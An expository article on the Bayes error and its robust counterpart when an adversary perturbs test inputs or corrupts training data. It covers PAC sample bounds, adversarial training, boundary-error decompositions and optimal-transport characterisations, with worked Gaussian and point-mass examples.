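# The Bayes error rate and the limits of classification when an adversary corrupts inputs or training data

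## The Bayes error and the points at which an adversary can interfere

The Bayes error rate, or Bayes error, is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a given distribution of data. A classifier is a rule that takes an input, such as a patient's test results, and predicts a label, such as "ill" or "healthy". If two patients have identical test results but only one is ill, a classifier that uses only those results must get one of them wrong. The Bayes error is the rate of these unavoidable errors.

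The standard definition of the Bayes error assumes that nobody tampers with the data. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) lists security, finance and online platforms among the settings where people may deliberately manipulate training data. An adversary can instead alter the inputs to a trained classifier. In both cases the lowest achievable error may exceed the Bayes error, though for different reasons.

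### The lowest error on clean data

Suppose that each example consists of an input x and a label y, which is 0 or 1, and that examples are drawn independently from one joint distribution. This distribution determines how often each input occurs and the probability p(x) that an input x has label 1. Many papers use η(x) for p(x), which is easy to confuse with the η used for the fraction of corrupted training data. The ordinary error of a classifier, also called the standard, natural or clean error, is the probability that it mislabels a new, unperturbed example.

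The Bayes classifier predicts 1 wherever p(x) is above 1/2 and 0 everywhere else. The proof that no classifier does better takes two lines:

1. At a given x, the prediction 1 is wrong with probability 1 − p(x) and the prediction 0 is wrong with probability p(x), so no prediction there errs with probability below min(p(x), 1 − p(x)).
2. The Bayes classifier attains this minimum at every x, so its average error is also the smallest possible:

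Bayes error = E[min(p(x), 1 − p(x))],

where E denotes the average over inputs. Tossing a coin between the two labels does not help, because it only mixes the two error probabilities, and a mixture never falls below the smaller of them.

A one-dimensional example makes this concrete. Let the two labels be equally likely. Inputs with label 1 follow a normal distribution with mean +2σ, inputs with label 0 follow one with mean −2σ, and both have standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule gives

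p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4x/σ)),

which crosses 1/2 at x = 0. The Bayes classifier therefore predicts 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x. It errs when an input lands more than two standard deviations from its class mean on the side of the other class, and that happens with probability 2.3%. Nearly all of these errors come from a narrow band. Only about 16% of inputs lie within σ of the threshold, yet they account for 94% of the mistakes. At x = σ the label is already 98% certain.

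The Bayes error of 2.3% is specific to this distribution and this measurement. Suppose a second instrument takes a reading with the same means and spread, and with noise independent of the first's. The sum of the two readings has mean ±4σ and standard deviation √2σ, so each class mean is 2.83 standard deviations from the threshold instead of 2, and the Bayes error drops to 0.23%. Discarding information can raise the error: if the first instrument recorded only the absolute value of x, the two classes would have identical distributions and the Bayes error would be 50%. Processing an input can never lower the Bayes error, because the processing and any classifier applied after it together form a classifier of the original input.

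More data of the same kind does not reduce the Bayes error. Ten million examples from the first instrument would let a learner place its threshold almost exactly at zero, and its error would settle at 2.3%. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) uses the extreme case, in which a separate fair coin toss decides each label, to explain why learning needs some regularity in the data. In that case p(x) is 1/2 everywhere, and no amount of data yields a useful predictor.

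The Bayes error depends on the unknown p(x), so people must estimate it to use it on real data. *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (2026) gives two reasons to do so. A model whose test error is close to the Bayes error has little left to gain from a better architecture, and a test error below the Bayes error suggests that test data have leaked into training. The second inference needs a large test set. In the Gaussian example, the Bayes classifier has about a 10% chance of making no mistakes on 100 test examples, even without a leak.

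A common estimator replaces p(x) with a "soft label" c, a probability supplied by human annotators or a model, and averages min(c, 1 − c) over a sample. It is unbiased when the soft labels equal the true p(x). Calibration is too weak a condition, since it only requires that a fraction c of the examples with soft label c have label 1. If every input in the Gaussian example gets the soft label 1/2, the labels are perfectly calibrated because half of the examples have label 1, but the estimate is 50% and the true value is 2.3%. A similar failure occurred with CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark, where soft labels from human annotators produced an estimate above the test error of a leading classifier, even though the true Bayes error cannot exceed any classifier's error.

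### What a learner can reach from a sample

A learner does not know p(x) and must choose a classifier using n training examples. The classifier's excess error is its ordinary error minus the Bayes error. This equals the average over all inputs of a quantity that is |2p(x) − 1| where its prediction differs from the Bayes classifier's and zero elsewhere. Disagreeing with the Bayes classifier therefore adds more error where the label is more certain. In the Gaussian example, a threshold at σ/2 instead of 0 gives an ordinary error of 3.7%, an excess of 1.4 percentage points. Moving the threshold to σ gives 8.0%, an excess of 5.7 points, so the second half of the shift adds about three times as much error as the first.

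Most theory lets the learner choose from a fixed hypothesis class, such as all thresholds on a line or all neural networks of a given shape. The excess error then splits into two parts, which *On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) sets out under their usual names:

excess error = (learner's error − best error in the class) + (best error in the class − Bayes error).

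The first bracket is the estimation error and the second is the approximation error. A richer class tends to shrink the approximation error and enlarge the estimation error, because a learner with more classifiers to choose from is more likely to pick one that fits chance patterns in its sample. In the Gaussian example, the class of thresholds happens to contain the Bayes classifier, so the approximation error is zero. With a different distribution, the best threshold could do much worse than the Bayes classifier, and more data would not reduce that gap either.

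The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) defines it as the largest number d such that the class can produce all 2^d labellings of some set of d points. For example, the rules "predict 1 when x is above t" can give a single point either label, but they can never label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0, so d = 1. Straight lines in the plane have d = 3.

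Empirical risk minimisation, the most natural way to choose a hypothesis from a class, returns one that makes the fewest errors on the training set. How well it works depends on what the learner may assume. In the realizable case, some hypothesis in the class has zero error. In the agnostic case, none need be perfect, and the goal is to come within ε of the best error in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set. A learner that meets such a goal is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) defines the two cases so that they differ only in which distributions the learner must handle. In the agnostic case it must handle all distributions, and in the realizable case only those for which the class contains a perfect hypothesis. The Gaussian example is not realizable for any class, because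 its Bayes error is above zero. Even a problem with zero Bayes error may not be realizable, because the class may not contain a perfect hypothesis.

In the realizable case, empirical risk minimisation succeeds with high probability if it has enough training examples. Suppose a class has N hypotheses, one of them perfect. The method returns a hypothesis with no training errors, so it can fail only if some bad hypothesis, with error above ε, also gets all n training examples right. Any one bad hypothesis does so with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than exp(−εn). The probability that at least one does is therefore at most N·exp(−εn), which falls to the allowed failure probability δ once n reaches ln(N/δ)/ε. With 1,000 hypotheses, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, 991 examples are enough. For an infinite class, the VC dimension plays the role of ln N.

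The argument depends on clean data because it requires the perfect hypothesis to have no training errors. If even one label is false, the perfect hypothesis disagrees with the training set, while a worse one may fit it exactly.

When no hypothesis is perfect, the learner has to compare error rates instead of looking for a zero. An error rate measured on n examples fluctuates by an amount of order 1/√n, so telling apart two hypotheses whose errors differ by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie--Read Divergences* (2026) gives the optimal sample sizes, up to constant factors, as

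- (d + ln(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case,
- (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case.

For d = 10 and ε = 1%, leaving out constants and the term in δ, that is 1,000 examples against 100,000.

Empirical risk minimisation attains the agnostic figure. In the realizable case its guarantee carries an extra factor of about ln(1/ε) on d, and according to the history in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) no method that must return a member of the class can remove this factor for every class. Steve Hanneke removed it in 2016 with a learner that may return a classifier from outside the class. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) covers the range in between, with a learner whose guarantee passes from one rate to the other as the best error in the class grows from zero. Lightly mislabelled data fall in this range: if the class contains a perfect rule and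 chance flips a few labels, that rule disagrees with a small fraction of the examples. (The symbol L* in that paper stands for the best error in the class. Elsewhere in the literature it often stands for the Bayes error, and the two coincide only when the approximation error is zero.)

None of these guarantees ensures that a classifier reaches the Bayes error itself. Some methods, such as a majority vote among a slowly growing number of nearest neighbours, approach it on every distribution as the sample grows. But on some distributions they approach it arbitrarily slowly, so no single sample size is enough for all distributions.

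### Two places to attack

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they occur. At the training stage, an attacker may control part of the training data or their labels, which NIST calls poisoning. (NIST also counts attacks on a model's parameters or code, but these are problems of computer security more than of statistics.) At the deployment stage, the model is already fixed, and the attacker makes small changes to its inputs that change its predictions. This is called evasion, and the modified inputs are called adversarial examples. Backdoor attacks combine the two stages. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to the inputs that the model should get wrong.

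Corruption at test time changes the quantity that the learner should minimise. If an adversary can move each input by up to a distance r, the attack radius, the prediction for an input x must stay correct at every point within r of x. The robust error is the probability that some perturbation within this radius makes the prediction differ from the example's label. It is never below the ordinary error, because the adversary can leave the input unchanged. The proof that the Bayes classifier is optimal no longer applies, because it relies on choosing the best label at each x separately. The robust error at x also depends on the predictions at neighbouring points, so a change that helps one example can hurt another. The lowest robust error of any classifier, called the robust Bayes error, replaces the Bayes error as the benchmark.

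The standard method for lowering the robust error is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts a classifier f to minimise its average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss near each example:

minimise over f: (1/n) Σᵢ max { loss(f(x′), yᵢ) : ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ r }.

In practice, the trainer alternates between two steps. First, an attack algorithm searches the ball of radius r around each training input for the point where the current classifier's loss is highest. The trainer then updates the classifier to reduce the loss at those points and repeats the search, because the worst points move when the classifier changes. The loss is usually a surrogate such as the logistic loss, since the gradient of the error count is zero almost everywhere. For neural networks the search is only approximate, so a classifier can look robust in training because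 the search missed a perturbation that causes an error. Adversarial training normally starts from clean data, and the trainer perturbs the inputs but keeps their correct labels.

When an adversary corrupts only the training data, the test examples are clean, so p(x), the Bayes classifier and the Bayes error stay the same, but the learner has worse evidence about them. If tampered data lead a learner in the Gaussian example to put its threshold at σ, its test error is 8.0%. The best possible error is still 2.3%, so the other 5.7 percentage points are excess error. The learner may have no way to detect this. Diochnos distinguishes a hypothesis's true error from its disagreement rate, which is how often it contradicts examples from a possibly faulty source. A learner with corrupted data can measure only the disagreement rate, and the hypothesis with the lowest disagreement rate need not have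 the lowest true error.

The harm depends on what the adversary may alter and on whether chance or the adversary picks the examples. The adversary may control only the labels, only the inputs (NIST's "clean-label" poisoning), or both. Diochnos reserves the word "noise" for processes in which chance decides where tampering can occur, and uses "poisoning" when an adversary with a fixed budget selects the targets. Even under noise, an adversary may decide what happens at the points chance has selected, as in malicious noise. In the nasty noise model, by contrast, the adversary sees the whole clean sample and also picks the points.

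The corruption rate η is a fraction of the data, so a larger sample does not necessarily remove the effect of corruption. At η = 1%, a training set of 1,000 examples contains about 10 corrupted ones, and a set of a million contains about 10,000. Chance fluctuations average out as n grows, but an adversary can make all 10,000 corrupted examples bias the classifier toward the same error.

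## What the Bayes error becomes when test inputs can be perturbed

The robust error assumes an adversary who knows both the classifier f and the label y of each example. In symbols,

robust error of f = E[max { 1(f(x′) ≠ y) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r }],

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The robust Bayes error equals the Bayes error at r = 0. It never falls as r grows, because an adversary with a larger radius can still make all the smaller moves. It also never exceeds the share of the rarer label. A classifier that always predicts the commoner label ignores its input, so no perturbation changes its prediction.

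Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, describes a classifier by the region A where it predicts 1. An example with label 0 counts as an error if x lies within r of A, and an example with label 1 counts as an error if x lies within r of the complement of A. Hence

robust error of A = P(y = 0 and x within r of A) + P(y = 1 and x within r of the complement of A).

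An input within r of both regions counts as an error whichever label it has. Every boundary between the two predictions is therefore surrounded by a strip of width 2r, centered on the boundary, where the classifier always fails. Adding a boundary reduces the total error only if it prevents more errors than the strip introduces. In one of Frank's examples, inputs lie between −1 and 1 and a third of them have label 0. The robust Bayes error rises from 22.2% at r = 0 to 33.3% at r ≈ 0.22. From that radius on, the best classifier has no boundary and always predicts 1.

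### The Gaussian example under attack

In the example with class means at ±2σ, the Bayes classifier puts its threshold at 0. Under attack it fails on a label-1 input whenever x is at most r, which means at least 2σ − r below the class mean. By symmetry, label-0 inputs fail equally often. For r below 2σ, the robust error of this threshold is therefore

Φ(−(2σ − r)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives 2.3% at r = 0, 6.7% at σ/2, 15.9% at σ and 30.9% at 1.5σ.

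No classifier does better. To see why, consider an adversary who subtracts r from every label-1 input and adds r to every label-0 input, without looking at the classifier. The shifted data again consist of two normal distributions with standard deviation σ, now with means ±(2σ − r), and their Bayes error is exactly Φ(−(2σ − r)/σ). Every classifier has at least this ordinary error on the shifted data. Its robust error is at least as high, because the shift is one of the attacks that the robust error allows. At r = 2σ the shifted distributions coincide and the bound reaches 50%. It stays there for larger r, since the adversary can still choose to shift by only 2σ, and a constant classifier attains it. (Optimal transport extends this argument to distributions without such convenient symmetry.)

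Frank shows that the midpoint threshold is optimal exactly when r is at most half the distance between the means, and that constant classifiers are optimal exactly when r is at least that. Beyond this point, the Bayes classifier has a higher robust error than a constant classifier (84.1% against 50% at r = 3σ).

The best threshold stays at 0 for every r up to 2σ only because the example is symmetric. In general, slightly raising the threshold a exposes label-1 inputs near a + r to attack and protects label-0 inputs near a − r. These effects balance at the best threshold, so the density of label-1 inputs at a + r equals the density of label-0 inputs at a − r, each weighted by how common the label is. When r = 0, this is the usual condition that both labels are equally likely at the threshold.

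Frank also considers two normal distributions with the same mean and different spreads, where the balance point moves a long way. Suppose the labels are equally likely, and the standard deviation is 1 for label 1 and 2 for label 0. The Bayes classifier predicts 1 when |x| is below 1.36, and its error is 33.9%. At r = 0.5, Frank's formula widens this interval to |x| below 2.35, which gives a robust error of 45.5%. The Bayes classifier has a robust error of 51.9% at this radius, worse than always guessing the same label.

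### When the two limits differ

Two simple conditions make the Bayes error and the robust Bayes error equal. The first is that every label-1 input is more than 2r from every label-0 input. Consider a classifier that predicts 1 at exactly the points within r of some label-1 input. Perturbed label-1 inputs stay in this region and perturbed label-0 inputs never reach it, so both errors are zero.

If the gap between the classes is narrower than 2r, the Bayes error can be zero while the robust Bayes error is positive. Let x be uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, with label 1 exactly when x is positive. The threshold at 0 makes no ordinary errors, but under attack it fails on all inputs within r of 0, which have probability r. No classifier can do better when r is at most 1/2. To see this, pair each label-1 input x between 0 and 2r with the label-0 input x − 2r. The adversary can move both to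 x − r, the point halfway between them, where any prediction is wrong for one of the two. Every classifier therefore fails on at least half of the inputs between −2r and 2r, and that half has probability r. At r = 0.1, the robust Bayes error is 10%.

The other condition is that one label is the better guess everywhere. If p(x) = 0.9 for every x, the Bayes classifier always predicts 1 and errs on 10% of examples. An adversary cannot change a constant prediction, so the classifier's robust error is also 10%, at any radius. Noisy labels alone therefore do not let an adversary raise the minimum error. An adversary can raise it when a good classifier has to give different predictions to inputs that lie close together.

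### Splitting the robust error

An example adds to the robust error for one of two reasons. Either the classifier already gets it wrong, in which case the adversary can leave it alone, or the classifier gets it right and some perturbation changes the prediction. Since these cases exclude each other,

robust error = ordinary error + P(f(x) = y, and f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within r of x).

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) calls the last term the boundary error and uses the split to design a training method, TRADES. One part of the TRADES loss encourages accuracy, and the other pushes the decision boundary away from the data. In the Gaussian example at r = σ, the robust error of 15.9% is the sum of 2.3% ordinary error and 13.6% boundary error.

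The boundary error depends on the labels, because it counts only correctly classified examples. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, replace it with a quantity that does not. Their boundary susceptibility probability, B, is the probability that some point within r of x gets a different prediction from x itself, whether or not the prediction at x was correct. Let E₀ be a classifier's ordinary error minus the Bayes error, and let Eᵣ be its robust error minus the same Bayes error. Then for every classifier and every distribution,

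½(E₀ + B) ≤ Eᵣ ≤ E₀ + B.

The proof compares the three quantities at a single input x. The Bayes classifier errs at x with probability 1/2 − Δ, where Δ = |p(x) − 1/2|.

1. If no perturbation changes the prediction at x, the attack has no effect there. The input adds the same amount to Eᵣ as to E₀, and nothing to B.
2. If some perturbation does change it, both predictions are within the adversary's reach, and the example is an error whatever its label. The input then adds 1 − (1/2 − Δ) = 1/2 + Δ to Eᵣ. It adds 1 to B and at most 2Δ to E₀. Since Δ is at most 1/2, the amount 1/2 + Δ is at most 1 and at least half of 1 + 2Δ.

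Averaging over x gives the theorem. Zhang and colleagues state it for inputs in a unit cube, but this argument works without that restriction. For the Gaussian threshold at r = σ, E₀ is zero and B is 15.7%, so Eᵣ must lie between 7.9% and 15.7%, and its true value is 13.6%. The bounds cannot be tightened in general, because Eᵣ equals B for the Bayes classifier when the label is certain at every input, as in the uniform example, and equals B/2 for any classifier when both labels are equally likely at every input.

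The bounds can be loose by up to a factor of two, but B depends only on where the inputs lie and where the classifier changes its prediction. Someone with a reliable way to search for perturbations could therefore estimate it from many unlabelled inputs. Zhang and colleagues are interested in B for theoretical reasons, since bounds on it lead to rates for learning from finite samples.

Measuring against the Bayes error makes Eᵣ positive even for the best robust classifier, so Zhang and colleagues split it again:

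Eᵣ = (robust error − robust Bayes error) + (robust Bayes error − Bayes error).

A better classifier can remove the first bracket, but no classifier can avoid the second, which is due to the adversary. Suppose a learner in the Gaussian example puts its threshold at σ/2 instead of 0. At r = σ its robust error is 18.8%, which exceeds the Bayes error by 16.5 percentage points. The misplaced threshold accounts for 2.9 of those points, and the other 13.6 would remain even with the optimal threshold.

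### Whether the label should stay fixed

All of these results assume that an example keeps its label when the adversary perturbs its input. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that researchers have no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk, and this assumption is one point of dispute. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, object that a perturbation may change the correct label. If two nearby inputs belong to different classes, a classifier that gets both right has to change its prediction between them, and the fixed-label definition penalises it for doing so. They think this explains why several papers had argued that no classifier can be both accurate and robust, even though people seem to be both when they recognise images.

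Their alternative uses a base classifier g, such as human judgement, to decide which perturbations count. A perturbation δ of size at most r is adversarial for f only if

- f agrees with g at x,
- g gives x + δ the same label as x, and
- f gives x + δ a different label.

The adversarial risk is the fraction of inputs for which such a perturbation exists. Suggala and colleagues consider classifiers that minimise the ordinary error plus λ times this risk, where λ ≥ 0. They assume that the learner may choose any measurable function, that g is a Bayes classifier, and that inputs with p(x) exactly 1/2 have probability zero. They prove that every minimiser is then a Bayes classifier, whatever the value of λ.

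The proof for the error count uses the base classifier g, which has the lowest possible ordinary error and, because it never disagrees with itself, zero adversarial risk. The minimum of the sum is therefore the Bayes error, and any other classifier that attains it must have the Bayes error as its ordinary error. A second part of the theorem uses the logistic loss instead and also requires p(x) to differ from 1/2 by more than some constant γ > 0 at almost every input. Suggala and colleagues call this condition mild because γ can be tiny. The Gaussian example violates it for every γ, since p(x) passes continuously through 1/2.

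Much of the result follows from the choice of g, because any base classifier has zero adversarial risk with respect to itself. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict returns when g is not a Bayes classifier, since different classifiers then minimise the two terms. The theorem also covers only exact minimisers, and near-minimisers of the ordinary error can be fragile even under the new definition. Suggala and colleagues show this with two spherical Gaussian classes whose means differ in only a few coordinates. A linear classifier weights these coordinates correctly but also puts a tiny weight on each of the many irrelevant ones. With a million irrelevant coordinates, unit noise and class means at distance 3 from the origin, its ordinary error is within 0.1 percentage points of the Bayes error. Yet a shift of 0.018 in each irrelevant coordinate changes its prediction on more than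 99% of inputs. The Bayes classifier ignores those coordinates, so these perturbations count as adversarial under either definition.

The two definitions give different results in the one-dimensional Gaussian example. If an adversary moves an input with label 1 from σ/2 to −σ/2, the Bayes classifier makes an error under the first definition, which keeps the label fixed. It makes no error under the second, because the Bayes label changes along with the prediction. At r = σ, the Bayes classifier has a robust error of 15.9% under the first definition and an adversarial risk of zero under the second. For r below 2σ, the definitions differ only in the size of the loss, since the threshold at 0 is the best classifier under both. Above 2σ, the best classifier is a constant one under the first definition and still the threshold at 0 under the second.

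Suggala and colleagues also show that fixed labels lead to the same answer as their own definition if the Bayes classifier has a margin, meaning that with probability 1 its prediction does not change anywhere within r of an input. In that case, every minimiser of the ordinary error plus λ times the boundary error is a Bayes classifier. (At λ = 1 this sum is the robust error.) If no Bayes classifier has such a margin, the conclusion fails once λ is large enough. The Gaussian example has no margin at any positive radius, but at λ = 1 its Bayes classifier remains optimal for r up to 2σ. At r = σ a constant classifier does better when λ exceeds about 3.5, because 2.3% + 3.5 × 13.6% is roughly 50%, the constant classifier's error.

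They tested the condition on two squares separated by a gap of width 2. Label 1 had probability 0.7 in one square and 0.3 in the other. Linear classifiers trained on 100,000 samples with the fixed-label objective kept an ordinary error of 30%, the Bayes error, for every r up to 1. When r was larger than 1, a perturbation could move an input past the middle of the gap, and the ordinary error rose if λ was large.

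The appropriate definition depends on what the label describes. If it describes the content of the input, as in "this picture shows a dog", a large enough perturbation can make the old label false, and it seems wrong to penalise a classifier for changing its prediction accordingly. The label should stay fixed if it describes the person or event behind the input. For example, an ill patient is still ill after someone alters their blood reading. For images, the choice of definition may matter little when perturbations are small. Suggala and colleagues cite a user study suggesting that CIFAR-10 lacks the margin for perturbations of 0.1 per pixel, which is larger than researchers typically use. They leave open whether it has a margin at the usual sizes.

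### Whether a best robust classifier exists

Anyone who knows p(x) can construct the Bayes classifier one input at a time, but cannot construct a robust Bayes classifier this way. The robust error always has an infimum, but there may be no classifier that attains it.

The robust error may not even be defined. It is a sum of two probabilities, and only measurable sets have probabilities. The set of points within r of A may not be Borel measurable, even when A is. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) avoids the problem by letting the adversary move inputs by strictly less than r. The points within reach of A then form a union of open balls, which is open and therefore measurable. If moves of exactly r are also allowed, the balls are closed, and one remedy is to use a larger collection of sets, the universal σ-algebra, which contains every set that is measurable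 under the completion of every finite Borel measure. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, prove that enlarging a set in this collection by r always gives another set in the collection.

Open and closed balls can give different limits. In *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023) place half of the probability on a single label-1 point and half on a single label-0 point, and set r to half the distance between them. The closed balls around the points share the midpoint, where any classifier must get one label wrong, so the limit is 50%. The open balls do not meet, so the limit is zero. At every other positive radius the two limits agree. García Trillos and colleagues prove that, for any distribution, the two limits differ at no more than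 countably many radii. The open-ball limit at r lies between the closed-ball limit at r and the closed-ball limits at all smaller radii, so the two can differ only where the closed-ball limit jumps. Because the closed-ball limit never decreases as r grows, it has at most countably many jumps. It has none in the Gaussian example, so the choice between open and closed balls makes no difference there.

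Awasthi and colleagues prove that a robust Bayes classifier exists when the adversary can move each input anywhere within a closed ball of radius r, in any norm on d-dimensional space, provided at least one of the two classes has a probability density. They take a sequence of classifiers whose robust errors approach the lowest possible value. The sequence may not converge, because the classifiers' decision regions could be ever finer stripes. Enlarging the regions by r merges the stripes, so some subsequence of the enlarged regions converges except on a set of zero volume. The density assumption ensures that this set has zero probability for one class, and Fatou's lemma, a standard inequality for limits of integrals, then yields a classifier that attains the minimum. They also show that some robust Bayes classifier has no thin slivers in its label-1 region, because each point where it predicts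 1 lies in a ball of radius r where it predicts 1 throughout.

This theorem corrects a version published at NeurIPS in 2021, which contained two errors, one in the definition of the no-slivers property and one in a claim about measurability in general metric spaces. The earlier version also omitted the density assumption and covered fewer norms. The corrected paper still says in one sentence that a robust Bayes classifier exists "for any distribution", but its theorem does not cover distributions without a density, such as two point masses. García Trillos and colleagues prove that, for two classes and closed balls, a robust Bayes classifier exists without assuming a density, and that its region can be an ordinary Borel set. Awasthi and colleagues only expect a similar result for open balls, but García Trillos and colleagues credit earlier work with a proof for two classes at every radius.

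Even when a robust Bayes classifier exists, it may not be unique. In the Gaussian example at r = 2σ, the threshold at 0 and both constant classifiers all have a robust error of 50%. Such ties affect whether adversarial training with a surrogate loss finds a robust Bayes classifier.

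## Calculating the robust Bayes error by matching points of opposite classes

In the uniform example, the adversary moved two inputs with different labels to the point halfway between them, where any prediction is wrong for one of the two. The same attack works on any two inputs with different labels that lie at most 2r apart, and matching such inputs in pairs gives the robust Bayes error of almost any distribution with two labels. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, call such inputs adversarially indistinguishable. Here, such a pair is called a conflict.

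### Six points on a line

Suppose the data consist of six equally likely points. Class A has points at 0, 1 and 5, class B has points at 1.5, 4 and 9, and r = 0.5. Two points of opposite classes conflict if they are at most 1 apart, so 1 conflicts with 1.5 and 5 conflicts with 4. These two pairs share no point, so the adversary can make any classifier misclassify at least one point from each pair. The robust error is therefore at least 2/6, or 33.3%.

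A classifier that predicts A below 0.75 and B above it loses exactly two points, the A points at 1 and 5. The other four points are safe because the adversary can push the A point at 0 only as far as 0.5 and cannot bring any B point below 1.

A classifier can lose fewer points than there are conflicts. At r = 0.75, the points 0 and 1.5 also conflict, bringing the total to three. But 1.5 belongs to two of these conflicts, so losing 1.5 and 5 resolves all three. A threshold at 2.5 does this, again losing two points.

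The best classifier's error equals the lower bound because of a result in graph theory. Let each point be a vertex and each conflict an edge. A matching is a set of edges that share no vertex, and every classifier gets at least as many points wrong as the largest matching has edges. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. If a classifier accepts errors on all the points in a cover, no conflicts remain among the others, and it can get them all right by predicting A within r of each remaining A point and B everywhere else. The largest matching and the smallest cover have the same size, by the König–Egerváry theorem, because every edge joins points of opposite classes.

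For these six points, the robust Bayes error rises in steps as the radius grows. It is zero below r = 0.25, 16.7% from 0.25 to 0.5, and 33.3% from 0.5 to 2. At r = 2, all three A points can be matched with different points of the opposite class (0 with 1.5, 1 with 4, and 5 with 9), so the error reaches 50%.

### From matching points to matching distributions

For continuous distributions, a pairing (or coupling) replaces the matching. It is a joint distribution of two inputs, x₁ and x₀, in which x₁ is distributed like the label-1 inputs and x₀ like the label-0 inputs. At least one member of every conflicting pair is lost, so for any classifier and any pairing,

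P(x₁ is lost) + P(x₀ is lost) ≥ P(x₁ and x₀ are at most 2r apart).

If the labels are equally likely, the robust error is half of the left side. The best lower bound comes from the pairing that leaves the fewest pairs too far apart, and it turns out to be exact:

robust Bayes error = ½ × (1 − D), where D = the smallest possible P(x₁ and x₀ are more than 2r apart).

In the six-point example with r = 0.5, the best pairing joins 1 with 1.5, 5 with 4, and 0 with 9. Only the last of these three pairs is more than 1 apart, so D = 1/3 and the formula gives a robust Bayes error of 33.3%.

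D is an optimal transport cost, equal to the smallest amount of probability that must move farther than 2r to turn one class's distribution into the other's. At r = 0, D is the total variation distance between the classes, and the formula gives the ordinary Bayes error.

Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier attains the bound. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a shorter proof based on Strassen's theorem, which states that D equals the supremum, over closed sets U, of

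P(x₁ is in U) − P(x₀ is within 2r of U).

Label-1 inputs in U can conflict only with label-0 inputs within 2r of U. If there are too few of those, the difference remains unmatched, and by Strassen's theorem there is no other obstacle to matching. U also defines a classifier that predicts 1 within r of U and 0 elsewhere. The adversary cannot make this classifier misclassify label-1 inputs in U, and it can move label-0 inputs into the region labeled 1 only if they start within 2r of U. The robust error is therefore at most ½ × (1 − the difference above). With class A as label 1 and r = 0.5, the set U = {0} gives a difference of 1/3, and its classifier gets 1 and 5 wrong under attack, as the threshold at 0.75 does.

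Pydi and Jog also show that, for equally likely labels, the robust Bayes error is 50%, the same as guessing, exactly when some pairing puts all partners within 2r of each other. A simpler bound uses only the average distance between partners. If W is the lowest average that any pairing achieves, the robust Bayes error is at least ½ × (1 − W/2r). This bound can be very loose. In the Gaussian example W is 4σ, so the bound is zero or negative up to r = 2σ, and at r = 3σ it gives 16.7% when the true value is 50%.

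When the classes have unequal weights, part of the more common class must stay unpaired. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* extends Strassen's theorem to this case. The robust Bayes error is then the largest amount of the rarer class's probability that can be paired with inputs of the more common class within a distance of 2r, where no input is paired with more probability than its own.

The distance 2r is correct only if a point exists halfway between the two inputs. Suppose that inputs must be whole numbers and r = 1.5. The points 0 and 3 are exactly 2r apart, but the adversary can move the first only up to 1 and the second only down to 2, so they never meet. Bhagoji and colleagues avoid this problem by defining two inputs as conflicting when the adversary can move both to the same point. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, proves a lower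 bound of the same form for a broad family of attacks, including ones that erase pixels. The bound is not always attainable, but he states that equality holds for distance-limited attacks when midpoints exist.

### The problem as a game

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* describes the same problem as a zero-sum game. The classifier chooses the region where it predicts 1, and the adversary chooses where to move the inputs of each class, by at most r each. The robust Bayes error is the outcome when the classifier commits first and the adversary responds. If the adversary commits first, the classifier faces an ordinary problem on the moved data and can achieve its Bayes error, so the adversary picks the moved data with the highest Bayes error. The paper proves that both orders give the same value in ordinary d-dimensional space, and in other spaces with midpoints:

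robust Bayes error = the highest Bayes error that the adversary can create by moving each input at most r.

It also proves that the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve alone. In the six-point example with r = 0.5, the adversary can move the points at 1 and 1.5 to 1.25, and those at 4 and 5 to 4.5. Each location then holds one point of each class, so any classifier makes at least two errors. The threshold at 0.75 makes exactly two, and no other attack causes it to make more.

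The limit applies to each input separately, and an adversary limited only in average movement would be stronger. Suppose the labels are equally likely, every label-1 input is at 0, and the label-0 inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. If no input may move more than 0.3, only label-0 inputs up to 0.6 conflict with label 1, and the robust Bayes error is 30%. If only the average movement in each class must stay below 0.3, the adversary can halve every label-0 input and spread the label-1 inputs evenly between 0 and 0.5. Each class then moves by 0.25 on average, and the two become identical, so the error is 50%.

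Dohmatob concludes from his formulas that practitioners should train normally on attacked data instead of using adversarial training. The equilibrium does not justify this in general, because a classifier can do as well as possible against one fixed attack and still be vulnerable to others. A threshold at 1.1 makes two errors on the six points after the attack has moved them, which is the fewest possible. But an adversary who responds to this threshold can move the point at 1 above it and the point at 1.5 below it. The point at 5 is misclassified either way, so the threshold's robust error is 50%.

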